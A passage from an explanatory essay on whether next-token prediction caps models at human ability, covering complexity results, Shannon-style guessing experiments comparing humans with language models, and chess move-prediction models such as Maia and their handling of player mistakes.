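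Next-token probabilities make it easy to continue a text from a given opening, but not to write towards a given ending. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that even when each next-token probability is quick to compute, finding the most probable complete text, or drawing one that meets a condition on the whole, can be intractable. (An autoregressive model produces a sequence step by step, each step depending on the ones before.) *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, assuming P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers can't be solved quickly), there is an efficient next-token model and an easily checked condition such that no efficient next-token model can produce exactly the texts that meet the condition. A comedian who already has the punchline works under a condition of this kind, and someone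 predicting the set-up has to allow for the punchlines that might follow.

### Generators and evaluators

In *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*, Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) distinguished two ways to model a source of strings. A *generator* takes random bits and outputs strings with the same frequencies as the source, while an *evaluator* takes a string and returns its probability. The researchers asked which of these a learner could build, in a reasonable time, from examples of the source's output.

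Kearns and colleagues describe a source that tosses some hidden coins and then writes a row of 0s and 1s. Each position in the row depends on a few of the coins, and it is 1 if any of them came up heads. With enough examples, a learner can work out which positions share coins from how often they are 0 together. A position that depends on three coins is 0 one time in eight. Two such positions are both 0 one time in 64 if their coins are all different, and one time in 16 if they have two coins in common. Once the learner has worked out the whole arrangement, it can produce rows with the same probabilities as the source. But many combinations of coins could have produced any particular row, and finding that row's probability means counting them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-hard, even when no position depends on more than three coins. Theorists believe #P-hard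 problems are even harder than NP-complete problems.

An evaluator can't see the source's coin tosses, so it has to consider every possible combination, while the source only needs the one it tossed.

Their last example comes closer to imitation without understanding. The source publishes a large number $N$, the product of two secret primes, along with a second number $y$. With some fixed probability, say 90%, $y$ is a perfect square in arithmetic where numbers wrap around at $N$. Without the primes, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether a given $y$ is a square. A learner can still imitate the source almost perfectly. It stores a large sample, picks a stored $y$ at random, and multiplies it by a random square. This turns squares into new squares and non-squares into new non-squares, so the output is new and has very nearly the right mixture. The learner doesn't know what the mixture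 is, and it can't learn to evaluate probabilities well if telling squares from non-squares is as hard as cryptographers assume. Unlike the reciter, this imitator would get past a judge of unlimited ability, apart from a small error that shrinks as the stored sample grows.

Generating can be harder than evaluating. Naor (1996), in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, showed this with a class of sources for which a learner can efficiently build an evaluator but can't feasibly build a generator. This doesn't contradict the earlier point that probabilities make sampling easy, because an evaluator in this sense gives the probability of a finished string, while sampling token by token needs the probability of the next token, which is a sum over every way the text could continue.

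*Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows how large that difference can be. It describes a language in which each text is a logic puzzle followed by one of its solutions. The puzzle gives conditions on a list of true-or-false variables, such as "A₁ is true or A₄ is false". Anyone can score a finished text by checking whether the solution fits. But a next-token predictor that has just reached the end of the puzzle must estimate the probability that the first variable is true, and a correct answer would settle whether the puzzle has a solution with that variable true. Deciding that is one of the standard hard problems. Lin and colleagues prove, under a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, that a next-token model would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text to get these probabilities even approximately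 right, however much data or training it had.

Their survey of alternatives sorts systems by which jobs stay easy:

| Kind of system | Scoring a finished text | Writing a new text |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictor | Easy: multiply the probabilities | Easy: draw one token at a time |
| Scorer of whole texts | Easy, up to a constant factor | Can be intractable |
| Writer with a hidden state | Can be intractable | Easy |
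| Lookup table of all texts | Easy | Easy, but the table grows exponentially with length |

A person setting puzzles belongs in the third row, since it is easy to choose a solution first and then write a puzzle that it fits. A language model that writes private notes before it answers belongs there too. Lin and colleagues mention early systems of this sort, and current assistants that reason before replying work in a similar way. The probability of an answer depends on all the notes that could have led to it, so estimating it usually requires running the model many times and counting how often that answer appears, even though the model computes a probability for each token it writes.

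The newest result in this line is about log loss itself. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) assume that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe. They prove that some sources can be efficiently sampled and efficiently compressed to the smallest possible size, yet every efficient next-token predictor has a loss on them that exceeds the minimum by an amount that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. The hash page is a rough illustration. A compressor that looks at the whole page can keep the 128-bit message, throw away the hash and recompute it later, but a predictor reading from left to right has to predict the hash before it sees the message.

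Mazor and colleagues also show that compressors match next-token prediction when they preserve dictionary order, so that a file that came before another still does after compression. Any efficient next-token model gives such a compressor, using at most 2 extra bits per file, and any such compressor gives an equally good next-token model. Reading order is therefore part of what makes predicting hard. These theorems don't establish how much ordinary prose resembles a page of hashes, and most of it surely doesn't.

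### Continuing someone else's text

In every case so far where imitation was easier, either the imitator chose where to begin or the judge was easy to fool. A judge could instead cut off a real document partway and ask the imitator for the rest.

The GAN's generator now has to find the message behind a hash it didn't compute, so it has to reverse the function, as the predictor did. The reciter can't continue the text, because no essay on its list begins this way. But the mumbler recovers, because real text is so improbable as random noise that a few words are enough to strongly favour the good model. If the good model's loss is 3 bits per token and the noise's is 15.6, then after two real tokens the odds are roughly 400,000 to one in favour of the good model, even though they started at 99 to 1 in favour of the noise. From there the mumbler writes almost exactly as the good model would, and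 its 6.6-bit penalty falls almost entirely on the first word or two. Theis and colleagues similarly note that a mixture that produces terrible pictures from scratch still works well for filling in the missing part of a picture.

An imitator must also produce continuations with the right frequencies, and for that it needs to know about the writer. After a single 1, the two-regime alarm writes another 1 in 69.2% of cases. An imitator that has a perfect copy of the mechanism but starts it in a random regime will write a 1 only half the time, and a judge who can ask for a few dozen continuations will probably notice. To get the frequency right, the imitator must use the first symbol to revise its odds for the regime, which is the predictor's belief update. Similarly, when the friends may be in a bar or a restaurant, an imitator that always assumes the bar will write "beer" too often.

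If a program could continue any opening with the right frequencies, anyone could estimate each next-token probability by running it repeatedly and counting the results. An efficient program for continuing texts would therefore yield a reasonably efficient predictor, and small errors in the estimates would add only a little to the log loss. In the example with the secret primes, a learner can't efficiently build a good evaluator, so it can't efficiently learn to continue a half-written number with the right frequencies either. The trick with the stored sample works only because the learner writes each number from the beginning.

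An imitator of this kind doesn't have to state a probability, which saves some work. It could imagine a person at random, check whether that person would have written the opening, and try again until one fits. But it still has to find out what sort of person wrote the opening.

Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge questions a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart, falls between the two cases. The judge chooses the questions, but the machine can choose what kind of person to imitate. If it pretends to be a retired nurse from Leeds, it has to stay consistent, but it never has to infer whether the speaker is a nurse or a plumber. The game would be much harder if the machine had to finish a conversation that a real person had begun, and the judge knew that person.

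How hard it is to pass for a particular speaker depends on the judge. Someone reading one continuation couldn't tell that the speaker says "mongo" 20% of the time, so an imitator that never said it would pass. To catch the omission, the judge would need to know the speaker as well as the mind Yudkowsky imagined does. The belief in a ceiling at human ability is therefore partly right when people are the judges, because a system gains nothing from improvements they can't detect. This reasoning doesn't apply to log loss, which doesn't depend on what anyone can notice.

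## People as next-token predictors

A reader guessing the next word of someone else's text is in the predictor's position. If being a writer were enough to predict writers, people would be very good at this. Researchers have tested people's guesses since the mid-twentieth century, first with letters and more recently with the tokens that language models use.

### Betting on the next letter

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wanted to know how predictable English is, but he had frequency tables only for runs of up to three letters. People know far more about English than that, so he had them do the predicting. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a game in which the player guesses the first letter of an unfamiliar passage, learns the right answer, guesses the second letter, and so on. One player got 89 of 129 characters right, counting spaces, and made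 most of the mistakes at the beginnings of words and syllables.

In a longer version, the player kept guessing each letter until they got it right. With a passage that begins "There is no reverse on a motorcycle", one player needed 15 guesses for the *r* of "reverse" and 17 for the *v*, while the word's other letters took one or two guesses each. The first guess was right for 79 of the 102 characters. Shannon also ran the game on samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and let the player use a dictionary and tables of letter and word frequencies. With 100 characters of context, the first guess was right 80% of the time and the second guess another 7%.

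We can turn these counts into a log loss. A player who always put 80% on their first choice, 7% on their second and so on down the list would lose about 1.3 bits per character on average, compared with 4.75 bits for a player who spread the probability evenly over 26 letters and the space. Shannon took 1.3 as an upper limit on how unpredictable English is. He also calculated a lower limit of 0.6, but his proof of it assumes a player who always guesses in the best possible order.

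Fixed percentages waste some of what the player knows, since anyone is surer of the *u* after a *q* than of the first letter of a sentence. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets. The player divides their money among the 27 characters at odds of 27 for 1, so putting a fraction $p$ on the character that comes next multiplies the money by $27p$. If a player starts with one dollar and has $S_n$ dollars after $n$ characters, their average log loss is

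$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

Twelve Stanford students and professors bet on 75 characters from the same biography. They could read the whole book up to that point and use statistical aids, and they spent about four minutes on each character. Their average loss was 1.59 bits per character, and the best player's was 1.29. Combining all twelve players' predictions gave a loss of 1.25.

For decades, people seemed to predict text better than any program. Around 1996 Kontoyiannis, at Stanford, opened a paper by asking why humans were so much more efficient than machines at estimating the entropy of text. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* put the entropy of English below about 1.1 bits per character, a level no language model had reached at the time.

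Programs later caught up. A neural network of an older type than the transformer, trained on Wikipedia, had a loss of 1.44 on the same 75 characters, and 1.31 when it could keep learning as it read the book. The second figure is better than the average player's and close to the best player's 1.29. But 75 characters is very little text. A single character with a loss of 8 bits adds about 0.1 to the average, so the difference between 1.29 and 1.31 is not meaningful.

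### The same text for people and models

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, gave people the task that language models are trained on. Sixty players, paid $30 an hour, went through random web pages one token at a time, guessing the most likely next token and then seeing the right answer. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, then a well-known large model, was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1,400 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than GPT-3, did better than every player.

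Naming the likeliest token is not quite the task that models train on, because log loss depends on the probability of the token that came, likely or not. Nobody can write out probabilities for 50,000 tokens, and asking a player about the right token gives it away. The researchers therefore asked players to compare two tokens at a time. If $y$ is the right token and $r(x)$ is how many times as likely as $y$ the player considers $x$, then the player's probability for $y$ is

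$$p(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x)}$$

where the sum includes $y$ itself, with $r(y) = 1$. Suppose the right word is "beer", and the player considers "wine" just as likely, "tea" half as likely and everything else impossible. The sum is 2.5, so the player's probability for "beer" is 40%. To avoid asking about every token, the researchers took the alternatives from a small model, GPT-2 small, and corrected for how likely it was to propose each one.

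The players knew that one token came from the web page and the other from a model. A player who thought the model's choices looked just like the author's should therefore answer "50%" every time, which would reveal nothing about what the player expected. To prevent this, the researchers weighted the scoring so that players could expect the most points by stating their real odds.

People did worse than GPT-2 small in this game too. The evidence is weaker than in the first game because some of the 54 players found the scoring hard to understand, and all had to choose from eleven fixed odds between 1% and 99%. The calculation also treats everyone as having the same probabilities. Shlegeris and colleagues think people did poorly partly because they are bad at stating calibrated odds. They found that their method could understate a loss by about half a bit, but the gap between people and models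 was much larger.

GPT-2 small is much worse than these players at writing a coherent page but better at predicting one. Shlegeris and colleagues explain this by saying that a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones, including those that differ only in details that don't affect how coherent the text sounds. So being good at writing is not enough to make someone good at predicting writers, even when the text is ordinary web prose with no hashes or prime factors.

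One figure that had circulated for some time seemed to show the opposite, giving people a perplexity of 12 and GPT-3 a perplexity of 20.5. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the log loss, so these are losses of 3.6 and 4.4 bits per word.) Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a 2017 experiment in which people rated how human various sentences looked. The experimenters fitted a curve relating the ratings of several weak language models to their losses, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to find a loss for "humans". Nobody in the experiment predicted any words, so the figure reflects how human the raters found sentences written by people.

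### How much practice would help

The players had read all their lives but had spent almost no time guessing tokens, so lack of practice might explain their scores. Seven of them made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they were right 26% to 32% of the time, much like everyone else. This is only weak evidence that practice doesn't help. Over 500 guesses, luck alone shifts a player's score by about two percentage points, and an average over the whole session hides any improvement near the end. Five hours is also very little practice for any skill, and far less than a model gets in training.

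Some of the gap comes from the format. A token can be a fragment of a word or an odd piece of punctuation, and the players had never studied how GPT-2 divides up text. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because players no longer had to guess fragments or because the filter removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a podcast transcript, which found a smaller gap in the same direction: the pooled guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, against 36% for GPT-2.

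In the cloze test, psychologists ask people to complete an unfinished sentence such as "I purchased a ..." and treat the share who write a given word as its probability. This is impractical for unlikely words, because distinguishing the low probabilities of "banana" and "cassowary" would take millions of participants. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) notes that small neural models usually give better estimates of how hard a word is to read than cloze answers do. A reader's brain may therefore have finer expectations than the reader's answers reveal.

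Researchers can infer those expectations from reading times, because people read predictable words faster. Until about 2022, better language models also matched people's reading times better, but then the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that current models fit worse because they find words more predictable than human readers do. They attribute this to the models' better memory. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. A model that has retained the fact will predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", and many readers won't. Transformers can also give a probability near one to a passage that repeats something from many pages earlier, which people can't do.

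This evidence is mostly correlational, as Oh and Linzen say of some of it, but it suggests that practising the game would not close the gap. Better calibration and familiarity with tokens would help a player, but no one can read 15 trillion words. A commenter on the original forum post about the guessing game argued that people would easily beat these models if the models had only as much data and computing power as people get. People may learn more from the same resources, but the models predict better now.

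The experiments also tested people only on text by strangers. Kulveit pointed out that a model's advantage is its breadth, since it has to predict everybody, and that a person might do better with one individual they had studied closely. He imagined assigning each person one other person to read in depth.

### What brains predict

Kulveit made a more basic objection, that comparing "the GPT task" with "being a human" is something like a type error, because the first is a task and the second is a way of life that includes many tasks. A sensible comparison needs a task that a brain performs, and he suggested predicting the next sensory input, such as the activity of the light-sensitive cells in the retina.

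Whether it is harder to predict the Internet or the input to one's own retina depends on the standard of performance. Perfect prediction would be equally hard in both cases, since either would require understanding everything that can be understood. For example, a person who analyzes data from the Large Hadron Collider has to predict the results of enormous numbers of particle collisions. Predicting the Internet almost perfectly is harder than predicting the retina well enough to live an ordinary life, but only because the standard is higher. The actual performance of people and GPT-4 can't be ranked, because each would fail at the other's task. Similarly, a phone can store a 50,000-digit random number and no person can, but nobody concludes that the phone is more intelligent.

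Yudkowsky replied that he had not compared GPT's task with every kind of work a brain can be said to do. He had meant only that a system with human abilities would still fall short at GPT's task. The guessing games support him, since people could not match a model with 125 million parameters, let alone predict text perfectly. But Kulveit's phone example also applies here, since GPT-Neo-125M beat people at predicting text without having their general ability.

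Another commenter objected that training adjusts a model after every bad prediction, while nobody performs surgery on a person who guesses wrong. Kulveit answered that the brain does adjust itself slightly when what it sees doesn't match its expectations. He then asked whether offering someone a million dollars to prove P ≠ NP in the next five minutes would make them smarter. The commenter said no, but added that he had predicted his own sensory input rather well during those five minutes because he was sitting in a quiet room, and that closing his eyes had made it even easier. A model in training can't make its task easier in this way, because it doesn't choose the text it has to predict.

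In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares language models to people to answer those who dismiss the models as "just" next-token predictors. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a genome is too small to contain everything a person needs to know, so it builds a brain that learns. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain learns much of this by predicting the next sensory input and adjusting when the prediction fails. In the comparison, AI companies correspond to evolution and next-token prediction to predictive coding. Children learn to add partly because addition predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about the teacher or about reproduction. Similarly, a monk can decide to be celibate using a brain that evolved for reproduction.

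Alexander argues that the training task doesn't determine what the thinking looks like. Even when the task is literally to predict a token, the method can be surprising. Researchers at Anthropic found that when Claude predicts the end of a line of text, it represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in six dimensions and compares lengths by something like rotating the curve.

Predictive coding is still a theory, and Alexander calls the match between brains and models very close but not exact. Oh and Linzen call prediction a core principle of human cognition but say the details are not well understood. If the theory is even roughly right, though, it counts against the idea that prediction can't take a model beyond human ability. Brains would have learned much of what they know by predicting light, sound and touch, which mostly come from things with no intelligence, so a learner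 could become more intelligent than the source of its data. Kulveit agreed from the start that next-token prediction doesn't stop at human level, but objected to using the difficulty of the task to argue for this.

### Encrypted rock-paper-scissors

Christiano's version of rock-paper-scissors, in which you see your opponent's move in advance but encrypted, separates the difficulty of a task from the ability of a system trained on it. RSA, the cipher in his example, is based on a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can use the large number to encrypt a message, but nobody knows a practical way to decrypt one without the primes. (The opponent has to mix some random digits into the move first. Otherwise you could encrypt "rock", "paper" and "scissors" yourself and see which one matched.)

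Suppose developers train a system on this game for a year and it wins a third of the time. If the opponent chooses at random, a player who ignores the encrypted message and always plays rock wins just as often. So the score is no evidence of ability, no matter how hard it would be to break the cipher and win every round.

The same is true with log loss. A system that gives each move probability 1/3 has a loss of 1.58 bits, and one that could break the cipher would have a loss of 0. Cryptographers assume that no practical method gets noticeably below 1.58, so a system that becomes somewhat better at number theory gains nothing. Training adjusts a model in small steps to lower its loss, and in this game no small step helps.

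A hard task makes a system more capable only if partial progress earns a better score. In Yudkowsky's example of web pages that list hashes and their messages, partial progress doesn't improve the score, so a model that trains on them will learn little except that the characters look random. Kulveit made a similar point about lottery numbers, which some people try to predict without getting any smarter.

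Language models can predict ordinary text better than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues measured three related models on passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The model with 125 million parameters picked the right token 48% of the time, the one with 1.3 billion 55%, and the one with 6 billion 58%. Human players had managed 29% on web pages. The two sets of text are different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the models had evidently passed people while still very small, and they improved further with size. This is better evidence against a ceiling than the hashes are, although it concerns only one skill and doesn't show how far the improvement goes or what else comes with it.

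A score is evidence only of the abilities needed to get it. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock wins about a third of rounds against a random opponent, so winning that often doesn't show that a player can read their opponent. Similarly, a model can predict some of the text on web pages from knowing which words commonly follow others, and it can fill in "Tupelo" as Elvis Presley's birthplace if it has read about him. To show that a model has worked out what a particular writer was thinking, an experiment needs text that can't be predicted from word statistics and stored facts alone.

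## Chess players' mistakes

Chess players leave a detailed record of their mistakes. The website Lichess publishes billions of games along with the players' ratings, and anyone can check each move with a program such as Stockfish. By about the sixteenth move, most games have reached a position that no earlier game contains, so a predictor can't rely only on remembered games. Games in chess notation are also text, so a language model can train on them by next-token prediction.

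Playing well and predicting a player are separate skills in chess. A rating measures playing strength. In 2020 the average rating on Lichess was 1525, with one player in twenty below 1000 and one in ten above 2000. Researchers usually measure prediction by the match rate, the share of positions where the person played the move a program considered most likely.

### How often programs match people

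*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured match rates for players in nine rating bands from 1100 to 1900. It excluded the first few moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left. That left about 500,000 positions per band.

Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of the players' moves. Chess sites limit how many moves ahead it looks so that ordinary people can beat it, but the weakened versions don't play like ordinary people. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the versions that looked furthest ahead were generally the best predictors even of weak players. Leela, a program that learns by playing against itself, matched 46% at most. One version of Leela matched 40% of the moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

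The researchers then built Maia, which has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games to predict the move the person made. They trained nine versions, one for each rating band, on 12 million games each. Their match rates ranged from 46% to 52.9%, and each version did best on players close to the level it had learned from. Letting Maia look ahead, which makes Leela so strong, lowered its match rate by 5 to 10 percentage points.

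*Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. Its successor, Maia-3, comes from Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*. On a standard set of blitz games, which give each player only a few minutes, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves and Maia-2 52.0%. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7%. *Matilda* (2026) gives match rates by rating, for somewhat slower games than Maia-3 trained on:

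| Players' rating | Maia-2 | Maia-3, 23 million parameters | Maia-3, 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| Above 2800 | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

More than tripling the size of Maia-3 adds 0.2 points for the weakest players and 2.4 points for players between 2500 and 2800. We need to know how predictable the players are to tell whether 52% is a poor score or close to the best possible.

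### One position

Suppose a player finds the best move in some position 70% of the time. Another 25% of the time, they make a tempting error that wins a pawn but loses a knight three moves later. The remaining 5% is split evenly among ten other moves, so each has a 0.5% chance.

One predictor predicts as if the player were much stronger, giving the best move 97%, the tempting error 1% and the ten other moves 2% in total. Another gives each move its true frequency.

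| Move | How often the player makes it | Loss if the forecast was 97%, 1% and 2% | Loss if the forecast was the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 70% | 0.04 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Tempting error | 25% | 6.64 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Any one of the ten others | 0.5% each | 8.97 bits | 7.64 bits |
| Average | | 2.14 bits | 1.24 bits |

The first predictor does better whenever the player finds the best move, but it does so much worse when the player makes the tempting error that its average is 0.90 bits worse.

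No forecast can have an average below 1.24. Write $p_i$ for the frequency of each move and $q_i$ for the probability that the forecast gives it. The average loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{1}{q_i} = \sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{1}{p_i} + \sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The first part is 1.24 bits whatever the forecast. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and it can't be negative. This is because $\log_2 x$ is never more than $(x-1)/\ln 2$, so

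$$\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_i p_i\left(\frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1\right) = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i\right) = 0$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the last bracket is zero. The second part of the loss is therefore at least zero, and it is zero only when the forecast equals the true frequencies.

The frequencies here are conditional on everything the predictor knows. So, as with the alarm, greater intelligence can't lower the limit, but more information might. For example, the frequencies would be different for a predictor that could see the player's clock.

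The match rate doesn't distinguish the two forecasts. Both put the best move first, so both match the player 70% of the time.

If someone builds a perfect copy of the player and the copy chooses its own move, the chance that it makes the same move as the original is 0.7² + 0.25² + 10 × 0.005², or about 55%. A program that always plays the best move matches the player more often, 70% of the time. This may partly explain why the weakened Stockfish did badly. Its mistakes were not the ones people were making, so each one was a missed chance to match.

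### Systematic and random errors

Kulveit replied to Yudkowsky that, simplifying somewhat, people make two types of error. Systematic errors recur for a reason, and he thought the simplest way to predict one is often to emulate the process behind it. Random errors, like lottery numbers, follow no usable pattern. He added that a mind with limited resources would often waste effort by trying to predict his errors.

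If he is right, predicting mistakes may take little more ability than making them. In a new position, a predictor with a copy of the player could run it a hundred times and count its moves. The copy would blunder in about 25 of the runs, give or take four, so the predictor would have a good forecast without working out which move was best. A predictor without a copy has to find the best move, which the player finds only 70% of the time, and also notice the tempting one.

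The 25% in the example could come from either type of error. Every player at this level might fall for the trap at random, one time in four. Knowing who is playing then wouldn't help, and the lowest possible loss would be 1.24 bits. Alternatively, about a quarter of the players might always fall for it and the rest never, apart from the odd moves that everyone makes 5% of the time. A predictor given the player's group would then have a loss of only 0.45 bits and a match rate of 95%.

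Researchers have tested how much knowing the player helps a model predict moves. In *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), further training a general model on one player's games raised the rate at which it matched that player's moves by only half a percentage point when there were few games to learn from. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) reports an average gain of 0.5% from further training Maia-2 on particular players. These gains would be much larger if traps that catch the same people every time were common.

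The match rate may understate what the models learned about each player, however. Suppose half the players fall for the trap 10% of the time and the other half 40%. A predictor that knows which half a player belongs to has an average loss of 1.15 bits instead of 1.24, but its match rate stays at 70% because the best move is the most likely one in both halves. *Learning to Imitate with Less* also notes that the probabilities can improve more than the match rate does. It reports bigger improvements from a different method, which fits a new player to a set of players with many recorded games. Monroe and colleagues cite earlier work that could identify individual players from a few of their games, so players do have habits, even if knowing them helps little in predicting any single move.

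Knowing the circumstances of a move helps predict it more than knowing the player does. In *Otter* (2026), a model that saw only the position matched 47.6% of moves, and one that also had the earlier moves and the clock matched 55.2%. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) found that a model with clock information beat Maia-3, which has none, by 1.3 points overall and by 4.9 points when players were nearly out of time. Shuffling the clock readings among the positions removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points. Part of this lead may be due to Maia-3's training, which left out positions once a clock fell below 30 seconds, and false clock readings may hurt a model more than having none. But some errors that look random from the board are evidently predictable from the clock. A player short of time just moves, while a good predictor has to know how time pressure changes people's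 moves.

Monroe and colleagues raised their model's match rate from 54.0% to 55.4% by showing it the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Most of the gain was on weak players, while larger networks helped mainly with strong players. Monroe and colleagues think that weak play is simple to model but inconsistent, so match rates for weak players level off at around 50%, while strong players are more consistent but have reasons that are harder to work out. On this view, a more capable network is only slightly better at predicting beginners. This supports Kulveit on random errors, though the levelling-off in today's models doesn't prove that no better predictor is possible.

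McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also trained a network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, meaning one that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. On a test set where half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7% of the time from the board alone and 71.7% when it also had the ratings, the clocks and an engine's evaluation. For positions that had occurred many times, a larger network predicted whether more than a tenth of the players who reached them had blundered, and it was right 76.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that this may be easier than predicting a single player's blunder because grouping decisions reduces noise.

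There is less evidence about Kulveit's suggestion that re-running the process is the simplest way to predict a systematic error. Limiting how far Stockfish looks ahead crudely imitates a weaker player's thinking, and it predicts weaker players' moves badly. Maia predicts them much better without calculating any of the lines the player may have calculated. But none of these studies tested a faithful copy of a player's thinking, so they don't show whether such a copy would have predicted moves better than Maia.

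### Whether the predictor shares the mistakes

Given a low rating, Maia-2 predicts blunders that it doesn't predict at higher ratings. It might be less able to detect what is wrong with those moves at low ratings, or it might detect it and predict them anyway, as Yudkowsky's actress makes her character's mistakes on purpose. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested these two explanations on more than a million positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest ratings, then switches to the best move as the rating rises and stays with it.

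The researchers trained simple classifiers to read 172 facts about the board from the network's internal state, such as whether a particular piece was under threat. The classifiers were correct about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed between ratings. So the network still contained these facts at low ratings, even where the move it predicted didn't reflect them.

To test whether the same internal state could support better moves, the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, which converts the internal state into a prediction, to choose the best move. At ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer had trained only on internal states from the highest rating. Because the last layer can only reweight information already in the internal state, the information needed to find the better move was present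 while the network was predicting the blunder.

This result has limits. The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 finds the best move at some rating, so the ability was certain to exist somewhere in the network. They also trained a separate last layer for each type of problem, which in effect prepared it for that type in advance. These layers did worse than the original on most other types, so the experiment didn't produce a better player in general. The 172 facts all concern the current position, not plans several moves deep. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that ratings affect the network only in this way, or that language models work similarly.

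Maia-2 had also trained on the games of strong players. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a network trains only on weak players' games. They trained three language models on games in chess notation, with players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. They gave the models no ratings, picture of the board or rules, and estimated each model's strength by having it play 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish.

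The result depended on temperature, a setting that changes how a program samples from a model's probabilities. The program raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the worked position, a temperature of 0.5 raises the chance of the best move from 70% to 89% and lowers the chance of the tempting error from 25% to 11%. At temperatures close to zero, the program almost always plays the most likely move.

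At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500, stronger than anyone whose games they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a perfect model can't outplay the best player it learned from at a temperature of 1, provided that every player is equally likely to be the one moving. Such a model plays each move as often as its players do on average, so its results are the average of theirs, which can't be better than the best player's. They explain the gain at low temperatures as a majority vote. Weak players make different mistakes, and if each mistake is rarer than the best move, choosing the most likely move removes the mistakes. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* had already suggested this, without measurements, to explain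 why the weaker Maias seemed to play above the level of their training games.

The vote removes scattered errors but makes shared ones more frequent. If 60% of players fell for the trap, a program at a very low temperature would fall for it every time. The gain in strength therefore roughly indicates how much of weak players' weakness comes from scattered errors. Up to a rating of about 1300, a good deal of it appears to. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 can be thought of as a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a 1500 player is not a noisy version of a 2000 player. They show that moves vary less in the higher-rated data, although they could measure this only in positions that occur often, which excludes most of the middle of a game.

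The improvement was small in most positions and large in a few. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised its chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than five points in some. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

If a low temperature makes a program play better than the games it was trained on, it also makes the program worse at predicting the moves in those games. In the worked position, a forecast using the probabilities at a temperature of 0.5 has an average loss of 1.63 bits, compared with 1.24 for the true frequencies. Training on log loss teaches the model how often each mistake occurs, and whoever runs the model then decides whether it should make those mistakes.

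### Estimating the player's rating

Maia-2 and Maia-3 get the players' ratings as an input. A model that reads ordinary text usually has no such label and has to infer the type of writer from the text. Suppose again that half of chess players fall for a trap 10% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Players don't need to estimate their own strength to make a move, but a predictor that doesn't know which half a player belongs to starts at even odds. If the player falls for the trap, the odds become four to one in favour of the weaker half, and the chance that the player falls for the next similar trap rises from 25% to 34%. This is the same update as in the two-state alarm, except that the hidden state never switches.

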